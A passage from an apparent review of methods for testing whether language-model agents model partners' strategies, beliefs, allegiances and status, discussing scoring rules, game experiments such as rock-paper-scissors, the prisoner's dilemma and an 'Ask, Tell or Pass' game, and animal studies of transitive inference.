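where *a* stands for the partner's actual moves and *â* for the predicted ones. The function *φ* selects what to compare, which could be the moves themselves or something more abstract, such as the partner's goals. *D* measures the distance between the two. In their experiments, Riemer and colleagues compared the moves directly and counted the percentage of wrong predictions.

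The functional measure is regret:

Δ = Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *r*ₜ is the agent's payoff in round *t*, and *r*\*ₜ is what the best policy against this partner would have earned. Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret of an imaginary player that always makes the best response to the agent's predictions. If the imaginary player does well and the agent does badly, the problem is how the agent uses its predictions.

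They also use regret to judge the pool of partners. They draw two partners at random and calculate how much an agent would lose by playing the best response to one of them against the other. If the loss is zero, the agent has no reason to adapt. This check can mislead because a partner can have several best responses. A pool of tit-for-tat and a constant defector can seem to require adaptation, even though an agent playing tit-for-tat does well against both. The table of simple rules shows when this happens.

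It is better to ask the agent for the probability that its partner will cooperate than to count right and wrong predictions, because counting treats "probably" and "certainly" alike. If the tester wrote the partner's program and so knows the true probability *q*, the natural score for a forecast *q̂* is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of (*q̂* − *q*)².

An MSE is hard to interpret without a baseline, usually the MSE from always guessing 0.5. In the two matched histories from the earlier example, the true probabilities of cooperation were 0.87 and 0.55. If an agent estimates 0.7 for both, its squared errors are 0.029 and 0.023, compared with 0.137 and 0.003 for the constant guess. The agent has a much lower average error but does worse on the second history, because a guess of 0.5 is hard to beat when the true probability is close to 0.5.

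If the tester can see only the partner's moves, the Brier score replaces the MSE. It is the average of (*q̂* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the partner cooperated and 0 if it didn't. Its expected value is (*q̂* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is the partner's own randomness, so even a perfect forecast of 0.87 has an expected score of 0.113, while a constant 0.5 always scores 0.25. Cross-entropy, another common score, is the average of −log of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. When an outcome given a 1% chance happens, the cross-entropy is 4.6, while the Brier score for two outcomes can't exceed 1.

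Wang and Liu (2025), in *Observer, Not Player*, used versions of both scores for rock-paper-scissors, with a language model that only watched two other players and tried to identify their strategies. They objected to win rate because it combines pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck in one number. Their third score compares the true and predicted advantage of one player over the other. It can miss large errors, because a forecast that every round will be a draw and a forecast of half wins and half losses both imply no advantage. Wang and Liu then rescaled the three scores and averaged them, treating the Brier score as if it ran from 0 to 1. With three possible outcomes it can reach 2, so it can have more weight in the average than they intended. Reporting the scores separately is simpler.

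*SODE* (2026), an analysis of social behaviour among language-model agents, has two convenient scores for an agent's choices. The first is the agent's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. The second is its cooperation rate after both players cooperated minus its rate after a partner exploited it. Tit-for-tat gets the maximum of 1 on the second score. These scores can show that an agent treats partners differently, but not why it does so.

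### Good predictions, bad moves

The experiment that prompted these measures is now mainly of historical interest. Riemer and colleagues had open language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Llama-2 70B Chat, a model from 2023, predicted the partner's move correctly 92.1% of the time. Yet it averaged 0.857 points a round less than the best response would have scored, while random choice would average 1 point less.

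If it had acted on its predictions, it would have lost only 0.119 points. This follows almost directly from its accuracy, since 7.9% of its predictions were wrong and a wrong prediction leads to a draw or a defeat, which loses 1 or 2 points, or 1.5 on average. A simple learner that kept a table of past results and started without knowing the payoffs lost 0.083.

Riemer and colleagues then told Llama-3 70B its partner's actual next move. The model still lost 0.238 per round, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed maximising its reward. This is good evidence that the model was bad at using information, because it no longer had to infer the partner's move.

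The prisoner's dilemma results are harder to interpret. In the main experiments, each partner again always made the same move, so defection was always the best response and all regret came from cooperating. Llama-3's regret was 0.839 a round even when it knew the partner's next move. The long prompt was probably a large part of the problem, though reluctance to exploit a cooperator could also have played a role. When the prompt included an instruction to maximise reward, removing either the payoff table or the history cut regret from 0.767 to less than 0.25.

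A model can also play well while predicting poorly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, lost only 0.074 points a round in rock-paper-scissors while predicting just 63.7% of its partner's moves, so it evidently wasn't basing its choices on the predictions it gave when asked. Against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, the same model predicted 88.9% of moves but lost 4.789 points a round, compared with 0.248 for the table-based learner. Tests using only partners that always play the same move would have made it look like an excellent player.

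Newer models have narrowed the gap between estimating how a partner will play and acting on that estimate. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three open models in repeated games with random payoffs, against partners that chose each move with a fixed probability. Llama 3.1 70B got only about a third of the way from random to optimal play. It would have earned more by responding optimally to its own stated estimate of the partner's play. For GPT-5.4 mini, this shortfall largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

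Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found that GPT-5 beat human participants at rock-paper-scissors against programs of three reasoning depths, and that its lead was largest against the deepest. They replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z because language models have biases in the ordinary game. The comparison favoured GPT-5 because the humans had three seconds for each move and had to cope with changes of opponent as they met the three programs one after another. The models played each opponent in a separate game.

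The same study shows why a tester shouldn't infer good predictions from a good payoff. In its inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while the employer chooses whether to inspect. Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's choice before making its own raised its payoff by more than half, although its predictions were worse than chance. DeepSeek's payoff rose by about 40% with predictions no better than chance. DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of trials without the request and in about 40% with it. The request may have helped mainly by breaking up a habit of shirking that an employer program could learn to punish.

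### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

A tester would like to know whether an agent that plays well has worked out what its opponent believes. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, could check this directly because most of their opponents were programs with explicit beliefs. The game was again hide-and-seek with two places, and in each round the winner gained 1 point and the loser lost 1. The opponents included recursive k-ToM programs at depths 0, 1 and 2, a biased random player, a Q-learner and a win-stay lose-shift player.

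For each round, the researchers knew the probability *q* that the opponent would choose place 1 and the opponent's belief *b*, the probability it assigned to the language model choosing place 1. They used these values in three kinds of test.

In live play, each condition had 20 matches of 50 rounds, so scores could range from −50 to 50. The researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. As seeker, it scored 38.3 against the simple win-stay lose-shift strategy, winning about 88% of rounds. It did much worse against opponents that adapted, scoring 1.0 against the 2-ToM program and −8.6 against GPT-5.4.

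Making models spell out their reasoning had mixed effects. Xie and colleagues asked models to state the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before making their own move. This raised GPT-5.4's score against 2-ToM by 9.0 points a match as a hider (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1), but by only 1.7 as a seeker, which could easily be chance. Qwen2.5-32B's score against win-stay lose-shift fell by more than 25 points in either role. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B playing as seeker named the best reply to its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, so a model can predict a move and fail to identify the best reply to it within a single answer.

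In a fixed-history test, the model forecasts the opponent's next move from a recorded match, so its own choices can't affect the evidence. Training Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good replies had improved its live play against 2-ToM in both roles. But on six recorded matches, the version trained to give the full chain of answers forecast worse than a constant guess of 0.5, with an MSE for *q* of 0.131 compared with 0.052.

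Training directly on the opponent's probabilities worked much better, at least when the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings. The MSE fell from 0.081 to 0.010, well below the 0.059 for a constant guess. On a fresh set of matches, removing this information from the prompt raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training in which half the examples omitted the information reduced the error by about 32% compared with training that always included it. Forecasts improved for 1-ToM and 2-ToM but got worse for 0-ToM, the simplest opponent.

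Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 different amounts of help with recorded matches. When they supplied the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the probability of the next move to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 decisions, so it could do the arithmetic. Without the rules or the opponent's identity, it had to infer the opponent's belief from the moves. Over 216 decisions from 24 matches, its reports of that belief had a mean squared error of 0.027, which is a typical error of about 16 percentage points. A constant guess of 0.5 was more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.013 (about 11 percentage points), because the opponents' beliefs usually stayed fairly close to 0.5.

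A predictor trained on the same kind of match history forecast the opponent's moves with an MSE of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. The comparison isn't fair to GPT-5.4, which hadn't been trained on this task, but it shows that the matches contained enough evidence for better forecasts.

The researchers then replaced GPT-5.4's own estimate with the opponent's true belief. Across 54 decisions from six matches, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%, and its forecast error fell by about two thirds. The opponent's true belief also worked much better than beliefs taken from other matches, so GPT-5.4 was using the value it was given, not just responding to the presence of a number.

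GPT-5.4 may not have needed much reasoning to choose a good move once it had the opponent's belief. In both roles, the best action is usually to choose the place where the opponent doesn't expect you. If a seeker thinks you are hiding in place 1, it will look there, so you should hide in place 0. If a hider thinks you will look in place 1, it will hide in place 0, so you should look in place 0. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this short rule is enough to turn the opponent's belief into a good move. The result indicates that GPT-5.4's difficulty was in inferring the belief, but it rests on six matches and doesn't establish how the model used the belief.

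Hide-and-seek tests opponent modelling in general, not the detection of defection, because the players' interests are completely opposed and neither can offer or withdraw cooperation. The method would also work with a partner such as the Bayesian Reciprocator, which stores the probability that the focal agent is a Reciprocator too. A tester could score the focal agent's estimate of that probability, then give the agent the true value and see whether its choices improve.

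### A tournament and a change of partner

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 strategies, including those from Axelrod's original contests. Some games had a known length of 50 rounds, and others had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They report that the models matched or beat the best classical strategies and were usually willing to cooperate first, retaliate and forgive.

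This is weak evidence that the models identified their partners, because tit-for-tat has two of those traits and a slightly more generous version has all three. The prompt also announced an iterated prisoner's dilemma, which would remind a model of what it had read about the game. Part of the evidence is a count of matches won, which is an odd measure of success here because tit-for-tat can never finish a match ahead of its opponent. A constant defector can never finish behind, yet it earns less overall than tit-for-tat among partners that reciprocate.

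The partner-switch test is closer to what a tester needs. Singh and colleagues changed the opponent's strategy mid-game and counted how many rounds the player took to recover. They compared ten people with the tournament's best model, which they don't name.

The paper contradicts itself about how well the models adapt compared with humans. The abstract states that they rival or surpass human adaptability, but the introduction states that they adapt more slowly. The results table supports the abstract, since the model took 3.7 rounds to recover and humans took 5.4. The accompanying text also describes the model as faster, but it says humans cooperated more after the switch, while the table gives 62.3% for humans and 66.8% for the model.

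Other figures in the table look wrong too. Against fixed partners, the model cooperated in 81.4% of rounds and had a payoff of 4.25. A cooperative move earns at most 3 and a defection at most 5, so the highest possible average at that rate is 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37. The numbers can't all be right unless "payoff" means something other than points per round. The table also gives recovery times for games against fixed partners, which had no switch to recover from.

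Measuring recovery has a more basic problem. When a cooperative opponent began to defect, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly rose again, which Singh and colleagues describe as re-establishing a balanced response. But if the new opponent always defects, the best response is to stop cooperating permanently, so an agent that quickly returned to its old level of cooperation would be adapting badly. The models did better than humans on speed in these data, but the data are too unreliable to show that the models detected the switch. A better measure would be an agent's cumulative regret after the switch, compared with that of a Bayesian agent facing the same partner.

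### How these tests mislead

A model may respond more to the name or wording of a game than to its partner. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* reports that larger models cooperated in nearly every prisoner's dilemma where the moves were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", whatever the payoffs.

In a 2026 test, changing only the moves' labels, to "Circle" and "Square", made all four models switch to an erratic mixture of both moves. One smaller model cooperated 2% of the time when the prompt named the game and 100% of the time when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task. It was relying on recognising the game rather than calculating from the payoffs.

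By contrast, most models tested in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety scenarios built on game theory, defected in 490 prisoner's dilemmas that consisted only of payoffs. They were more cooperative in realistic stories, but adding explicit payoffs to those stories made them more selfish. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the best response unchanged, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that it substantially changed how often five commercial models cooperated, often in opposite directions, and that the effect depended on the language of the prompt.

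A cooperation rate from a single prompt is almost worthless as evidence of detection, because the wording can change how much an agent cooperates with everyone. The tester should run the agent with every partner under several wordings. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) provides two with identical payoffs. One calls the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect", and the other describes them as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person for personal gain. The tester should score the difference between how the agent treats reciprocators and defectors, which may remain even when a wording makes the agent more cooperative overall. That difference will disappear if the agent cooperates with every partner almost always or almost never, so the tester should discard wordings that produce either result.

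The action labels also need to be shuffled. Sobotka and colleagues found that their open models favoured whichever action was labelled A. When A was the best response, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they were much less reliable when the best response was B. If A always meant "cooperate", a tester could mistake this bias for trust.

Sometimes the history doesn't reveal the partner's strategy. The four stock strategies, for example, look identical until the focal agent defects, so whether an agent names the right one before then depends on luck rather than reasoning. The tester should score the agent against what an ideal observer could infer, and can ask how likely the partner would be to cooperate in the next round if the agent defected now. Three of the four strategies would defect, so if all four are equally likely, the right forecast is 0.25. An agent that is certain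 either way is overconfident, even if its guess turns out to be correct.

An agent may also need only a rough idea of its partner to choose well. Xie and colleagues point out that in hide-and-seek, every forecast on the same side of 0.5 leads to the same best response. A player that gives its opponent a 51% chance of choosing place 1 earns as much as one that correctly puts the chance at 90%.

The same thing happens with dispositions. In the earlier example, steady cooperation earned 2.7 a round with a reciprocator and 1.5 with a random player, while steady defection earned 1.4 and 3. If *p* is the probability that the partner is a reciprocator, cooperation is the better of these two plans when

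2.7*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) > 1.4*p* + 3(1 − *p*)

which holds when *p* is above about 0.54. An agent that puts *p* at 0.55 and one that puts it at 0.99 will both cooperate and earn the same.

A tester can learn more from an agent's choices by varying the payoffs to move this threshold. An agent that cooperates at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 but defects at 0.9 is acting as if *p* lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Because payoffs can change a language model's behaviour for other reasons, the tester should first run the same games with the true value of *p* in the prompt. If the agent doesn't change its move at the right threshold even when told *p*, the tester can't use its choices to measure what it has inferred.

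## Testing whether an agent tracks what others know and whose side they are on

In the matrix games, both players see the same moves and payoffs, so it hardly matters what the partner knows. Agents that work together often see different things, and to help a partner, an agent has to work out what the partner has missed. Asking a language model what somebody in a described scene believes is a weak test of this ability, because the training data contains many versions of the Sally and Anne story and the model doesn't have to act on its answer. The models that predicted an opponent's moves but didn't use those predictions to choose their own moves could have passed such a test.

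A test based on an agent's actions needs a penalty for acting. Suppose an agent can tell a teammate what is in a box, and their team gains a point if the teammate then answers a question about it correctly. If there is no penalty for telling, the agent can tell the teammate everything without any idea of what the teammate already knows. If the penalty is more than a point, the agent should never tell. The right choice depends on the teammate's knowledge only when the penalty is between zero and one point.

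### Ask, Tell or Pass

In a text game from 2026, the focal agent, player A, plays with B on the Blue team against C and D on the Red team. Players in a room know everything that happens there, while players outside know only who enters or leaves. Nobody can see inside the containers. After each scene, the focal agent learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. It can then ask another player about a container, tell another player what one contains (truthfully or not), or pass. Its team loses 0.5 points if it asks or tells, and passing does not change the score. A correct answer earns 1 point for the team of the player who gives it, and the first team to reach 4 points wins.

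In one scene, everybody starts in the room. B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. B will have to say what is in the bag.

B last saw an apple go into the bag, so B will say "apple" and score nothing. If the focal agent tells B about the ball, Blue loses 0.5 points for the message and gains 1 point for B's correct answer. If D had left the bag alone, B would have answered correctly without being told, and the message would have lost Blue half a point for no gain.

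Now suppose that C, an opponent, also saw the apple go in, left with B, and is asked the question instead. C is wrong about what is in the bag, which helps Blue, so the focal agent should pass. If D had left the bag alone, C would be right and about to score, and the focal agent could give up 0.5 to lie. Lying would change Blue's lead by −0.5 if C believed the lie and by −1.5 if C didn't, while passing would change it by −1. Lying is therefore better than passing if C is more likely than not to believe the lie.

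| Who answers, and what happened | Pass | Tell the truth | Tell a lie that is believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate B, apple replaced | 0 | **+0.5** | −0.5 |
| Teammate B, apple still there | **+1** | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Opponent C, apple replaced | **0** | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Opponent C, apple still there | −1 | −1.5 | **−0.5** |

The figures are changes in Blue's lead, with the best action in bold. An agent needs only a minimal theory of mind to choose correctly. It can note that B registered the apple in the bag, compare that with what the bag now holds, and check which team B is on. The contrast between a player who saw a change and one who missed it comes from the competitive-feeding experiments with chimpanzees.

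### How the models did

Twenty-eight language models released since 2024 and ten people played the game in 26 scenarios, which combined different states of knowledge and were grouped into four tasks. The table gives average scores for seven of the more capable models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6. For these scores, the models had to act without first writing out any reasoning. The last column shows scores from a control in which the prompt replaced the story with a list of who knew what.

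| Task | What the agent has to distinguish | Story | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Whether it stayed in the room and can pass, or left and should ask its teammate | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Teammate's knowledge | Whether its teammate stayed, or left and missed a change | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| True or false belief | Whether a teammate who left is still right about the container | 64.3% | 97.4% |
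| Teammate or opponent | Whom to help, whom to ask and whom to leave alone | 60.9% | 76.6% |

The teammate's-knowledge task is the easiest to pass with a behaviour rule. "Tell your teammate if it has left the room" gives the right action every time, because in this task the teammate who left always missed a change. The same rule scores only 50% on true or false belief, where the teammate has always left. Six of the seven models scored between 53% and 63% there, close to what the rule would earn. GPT-5.2-chat scored 98.3%, so the average hides one clear success. (A more detailed rule, "tell your teammate if somebody changed the container after it left", would pass both tasks.)

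Models did much better when they reasoned in writing before acting. With reasoning, they did well on the tasks about other players, and some also reached human level on self-knowledge. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning gave up half a point to tell B about an orange that B had watched go into the bag. With reasoning, it noted that B already knew, so it passed. The human participants had no difficulty with any of the tasks, though there were only ten of them.

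The payoffs might also explain the self-knowledge result. Five of the seven models scored exactly 50%, as they would if they passed every time. Suppose an agent has left the room and thinks the object it saw is still in place with probability *r*. Passing earns *r* points on average, and asking an honest teammate earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so asking is better only if *r* is below 0.5. An agent that considers an unseen swap unlikely should therefore pass, even though it knows it might be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in almost this way in one trial, and the scoring counted its pass as an error. But the models also did badly when asked only whether they knew for certain what the container held. Six of them averaged 61.5%, so the payoffs can't be the whole explanation.

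### What the controls exclude

A long story might confuse a model simply because it is long. To test for this, one control added events that changed nobody's knowledge, and another added more changes in what the players knew or believed. The extra events did not lower performance. Across 22 models without written reasoning, the average score on teammate's knowledge was 68.1% in the basic scenes and 70.2% in scenes with more events. The extra changes in knowledge or belief did lower performance among models that could do the tasks about other players. General difficulty with long texts is therefore unlikely to explain the models' errors.

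The list of states, with lines such as "B believes the bag contains an apple", tests whether a model understands the rules and payoffs. The actions and payoffs stay the same. With the list, the seven models rose from 64.3% to 97.4% on true or false belief, so they could choose the right action once the list gave them the beliefs. The rise also makes trained helpfulness a poor explanation for their needless messages, since a model sending them out of trained helpfulness would have continued to do so. But the list makes the task much easier, because the agent only has to check whether two lines name the same object.

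Seven weaker models gained little from the list. Their average score on true or false belief rose from 42.9% to 50.2%, and Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 40% to zero, apparently because it used the list as an answer key. The models had understood the scenes well enough to correctly answer at least 175 of 180 questions about what was really there.

The last control kept the story but replaced the action with a question that called for a one-word answer. Six of the seven capable models correctly named the object that the absent teammate believed was in the container 99.7% of the time. The seventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not keep to one-word answers. The 99.7% is not directly comparable with the 64.3% on the action task, because the question covered only scenes in which the teammate's belief was false. A model that always tells an absent teammate would also act correctly in those scenes. Most of the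 errors on the action task were needless messages to teammates whose beliefs were true.

The question "Does B know for certain what the bag currently contains?" offers a closer comparison. The six models answered it correctly 95.0% of the time, and the seven models scored 89.3% on the matching action task, so the gap between saying and doing is much smaller here. The controls still support a specific gap. The models could identify a false belief when asked, but without written reasoning most of them didn't check whether an absent teammate's belief was false before paying to correct it.

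### Other tests of belief and action

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives three possible explanations for such gaps. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the belief without connecting it to its choice of action. For the seven capable models, the effects of the list and of written reasoning favour the second explanation. The weaker models failed even with the list, so their failures must have another explanation.

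*Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) reports evidence that seems at first to contradict the list control. Lombardi and Lenci ran 200 simulated conversations with GPT-4o-mini, in which one character says something like "Can you open the window?" and the model picks the listener's next action from four options. If only the listener knows that the handle is broken, the listener should say so. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker is probably asking literally whether the window can still open. The model often chose wrongly, and spelling out what each character knew about the other's knowledge didn't help.

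The same model, GPT-4o Mini, also played Ask, Tell or Pass, where it scored 50% on true or false belief both with and without the list. It named the teammate's false belief in only 16% of trials, and every wrong answer gave the container's real contents. In both experiments, then, the model had trouble with the belief itself. Lombardi and Lenci's test differed in that its options carried no penalty and the model also had to interpret an indirect request.

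In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Two agents share a virtual room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. The first agent knows which box it is and is told either to help or to mislead the second. Over ten rounds, the agents move, turn, show facial expressions and occasionally talk. The box nearer to the second agent then opens.

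In one trial with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first agent correctly said that the treasure was in the light box, and the second acknowledged this. But the second agent's recorded preferences stayed at zero, and its only step was towards the dark box. Yan and colleagues call this a total disconnect between speech, belief and action. They didn't score stated beliefs across trials, though, so the only evidence that models knew the answer and failed to act on it is individual examples like this one.

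Their broader results do show that the models failed at the task. A 14-billion-parameter InternVL model moved and looked towards the correct box when instructed to help, but the second agent's choices were almost unrelated to these signals. Only a hybrid system with a hand-built theory of mind module made choices that depended on the treasure's location in all four conditions.

In this test, as in Ask, Tell or Pass, a model can produce a correct sentence and still take the wrong action. But here the model has to steer a body through a scene, and some models could barely move. Removing the images improved one model's signals. The experiment included no human players and no models above 15 billion parameters, so it can't separate poor social reasoning from poor control of movement, and it provides little evidence about the strongest systems.

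*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that newer models still have a gap between identifying what an agent believes and working out what it would do. In its scheduling task, some of five agents learn that an appointment can't move, while the others keep outdated calendars. The model has to state what each agent believes and, separately, produce the lowest-cost schedule that agent would propose. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 455 sets of beliefs right, but only 309 of the 455 schedules.

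Much of that shortfall probably comes from ordinary difficulty with scheduling. On a matched set of 335 schedules, giving Claude the correct beliefs in symbolic form raised its number of correct answers from 232 to 283, which removed only about half its errors. The schedules are also a weak test of perspective-taking. Yin and colleagues found that a planner using only the true calendars would have been right in 466 of 485 cases. In the other 19, an agent's outdated beliefs changed the answer. Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol each got 10 of these right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 19. A better test of perspective-taking would consist entirely of such cases.

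The choice of cases can also create a gap between how well models report what others know and how well they act on it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) placed models in household tasks with private information and limited messages. On the hard set, none of seven models completed any task in all three runs, though they answered 45% of questions about one another's knowledge correctly. Requiring three successes exaggerates the contrast, since Gemini-Pro, for example, succeeded in 6.7% of individual runs. The hard set was also generated mostly from tasks that leading models had already failed. On the standard set, the gap was reversed for Gemini-Pro, which completed 39.2% of runs but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly.

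*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that agents in gridworlds often represented information about the world more reliably than they acted on it, in tasks that didn't involve other agents' beliefs. To attribute a failure to theory of mind, a tester therefore needs a matching task in which the agent must act on an equally complicated fact about an object.

Inferring a person's mental state can be harder for a model than planning. In *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?*, players had to work out what someone believed and wanted in order to persuade them. People beat o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by 11%, but o1-preview planned better than people did when the game supplied the other person's preferences.

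### Announced and inferred allegiance

Ask, Tell or Pass states at the start who is on which team, so the focal agent never has to work out from C's behaviour that C will use information against it. It can follow the rule "never inform a Red player". The game therefore tests whether an agent uses a known allegiance, not whether it can detect cooperative intent. That is still useful to test, since the seven models reached only 76.6% on teammate or opponent even with everybody's knowledge listed.

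Their score for strategic lying was lower still, at 14.8% with the story and 28.6% with the list. That score reflects both ability and willingness to lie. The newest models in the main experiment, such as Anthropic's 4.6 series and OpenAI's 5.4 series, lied less than their predecessors, perhaps because their developers trained them to be more honest.

A tester could adapt the game by leaving out the teams. Suppose X has a false belief and is about to answer, and the focal agent thinks X is an ally with probability *p*. Telling the truth at a cost of *c* changes its team's lead by *p* − (1 − *p*) − *c* on average, while passing changes nothing. It should therefore tell X only if

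*p* > (1 + *c*)/2.

At the usual cost of 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. With announced teams, *p* is always 0 or 1 and the threshold never matters.

To estimate *p*, the agent also has to track what X knows. Suppose the apple in a bag has been swapped for a ball, X says the bag holds an apple, and X was equally likely beforehand to be an ally or an opponent. If X watched the swap, an ally might make that statement 5% of the time and an opponent 60%, which lowers *p* to 0.05/0.65 ≈ 0.08. If X left before the swap, X believes the apple is still there, so an ally would say so perhaps 95% of the time and an opponent trying to mislead only 40%, which raises *p* to 0.95/1.35 ≈ 0.70. At *p* = 0.70, the agent should correct X if the penalty for telling is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5.

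*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the same kind of update for a partner's degree of cooperativeness, and warns that an agent can mistake cooperation for defection if it doesn't understand how the partner sees the situation. When all players can see everything and are in the same position, the agent can estimate how a cooperative partner would act by considering what it would do itself. That method fails when players have seen different things, as they have in this game.

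An agent's movements alone can also show whose side it is on. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, built stag-hunt scenes for three hunters on a grid, where a hare is worth 1 point and the hunters who catch a stag together split 20. Their program calculates how the hunters would move under different arrangements, such as all three cooperating or two working together against the third, then uses Bayes' rule to infer who is cooperating with whom. Its judgements after a few moves closely matched those of 37 people. A tester could use such a program to set the correct answer for each scene, then check whether a language model shares information with the right hunter.

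Games with hidden roles come closer to testing this than games with announced teams. In Mafia, a secret minority tries to survive while the other players vote to eliminate suspects. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) questioned language-model players on copies of their conversations. In 30 games with a DeepSeek model, 86.3% of votes by players outside the Mafia went to the player the voter had just named as most suspicious. But when these players reported at least 80% confidence in somebody's role, they were right only 61.4% of the time. Their votes mostly followed their beliefs, but the beliefs were often wrong. The capable models in Ask, Tell or Pass showed nearly the reverse pattern, often failing to use a relevant belief they could state.

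When Karpov and colleagues asked agents the same question five times at the same point in a game, 46.7% of pairs of answers disagreed. A tester should therefore repeat each question before treating an answer as the agent's belief.

Winning such a game is poor evidence of understanding the other players. Mirakhor (2026) ran more than 8,700 games based on *Among Us*, in which impostors hide among a crew. Ratings based on wins reflected how well crew members detected impostors, but did not reflect the impostors' deception at all.

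In a hidden-role game with two sides, an agent can also do well by voting for whoever seems suspicious, without considering what each player wants, because suspicious behaviour always points to the same hidden side. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) added a Jester, who wins by being voted out. Across 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the Jester won 60–70% of the time. In 60–70% of GPT-4.1's games, its werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day, responding to the suspicious behaviour without recognising the reason for it.

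## Testing whether an agent detects status

Besides knowing who its allies are, an agent has to know which of them expect it to give way. For example, two allies may want the same slot on a shared server. If both insist on it, their jobs collide, and if both give way, the slot goes unused. Status decides who gets the slot, as long as both agents know which of them ranks higher.

### Three ways to learn rank

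The most direct way to learn rank is to compete. An agent that insists against a partner and keeps losing will learn from its own payoffs to yield to that partner. A Q-learner needs only two table entries per opponent, one for insisting and one for yielding, and these contain no information about how that opponent would treat anyone else.

*Social Knowledge and Signals in Primates* (Bergman and Sheehan, 2013) distinguishes badges of status, which are visible signs of an animal's lasting quality, from knowledge of individuals gained through past encounters and observation. Geladas, a species of monkey, regularly gather in herds of more than 500. Males don't recognise the calls of males outside their own small unit, but they have a bare patch on the chest that is redder in males with more females. Chacma baboons, which have no known badge, live in stable groups and remember one another. Among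 software agents, a badge might be a job title or an administrator tag.

A badge, such as a red chest, lets an agent yield to an opponent it has never faced. Doing so may not require much more than a record of past contests, though. If the agent has lost to others with red chests, the rule "yield to red chests" is enough.

Learning status by watching other agents compete is more demanding. The watcher receives no reward or penalty, so its own reward history doesn't record the result, and it has to remember it and later apply it to itself. An agent that yields to B and has seen B yield to C should yield to C without a fight. Psychologists call this transitive inference.

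### Transitive inference in animals

Pinyon jays, which are highly social birds, can work out their own rank relative to a stranger after watching the stranger interact with a bird they know. For example, a jay that yields to a flockmate has good reason to yield to a stranger that beats that flockmate. The jay can't have learned this from its own rewards, because it has never met the stranger.

Grosenick, Clement and Fernald (2007), in *Fish can infer social rank by observation alone*, used a longer chain of fights. A male cichlid watched A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat E, then could choose which rival to stay near. The important pair was B and D, which had never fought each other. Each had beaten one neighbour and lost to another, so a fish that only counted wins would have no preference. Lloyd, in *Fish Capable of Human-like Logic*, reports that bystanders typically chose the weaker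 fish, which is the safer companion.

The bystanders received no reward during the fights. They also faced B and D in an unfamiliar tank, so they couldn't rely on remembering which corner the losers had occupied. According to The Daily Cardinal's *One fish two fish dumb fish dead fish* (2007), their success there depended heavily on how much C had lost to B. This is slight evidence against the idea that the fish reasoned logically, since logic requires knowing only which fish won and which lost.

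An associative explanation fits the dependence on margins better. In the usual laboratory version of the task, an animal earns food for choosing A over B, B over C and so on. It may prefer B to D because B has gained some value from appearing alongside A, which is always rewarded, while D has appeared alongside E, which never is. A fish could learn such values in the same way by watching, without any food.

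Another possibility is a running score for each rival, like a chess rating. Before each fight, the watcher expects the eventual winner to win with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*w* − *l*)))

where *w* and *l* are the current scores of the winner and the loser. Afterwards it adds 1 − *p* to the winner's score and subtracts the same amount from the loser's, so surprising results count for more. The table shows the scores if all five rivals start at zero and the watcher sees the four fights twice, in the order given above.

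| Rival | Wins and losses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 wins | 0.91 |
| B | 2 wins, 2 losses | 0.29 |
| C | 2 wins, 2 losses | 0.09 |
| D | 2 wins, 2 losses | −0.14 |
| E | 2 losses | −1.15 |

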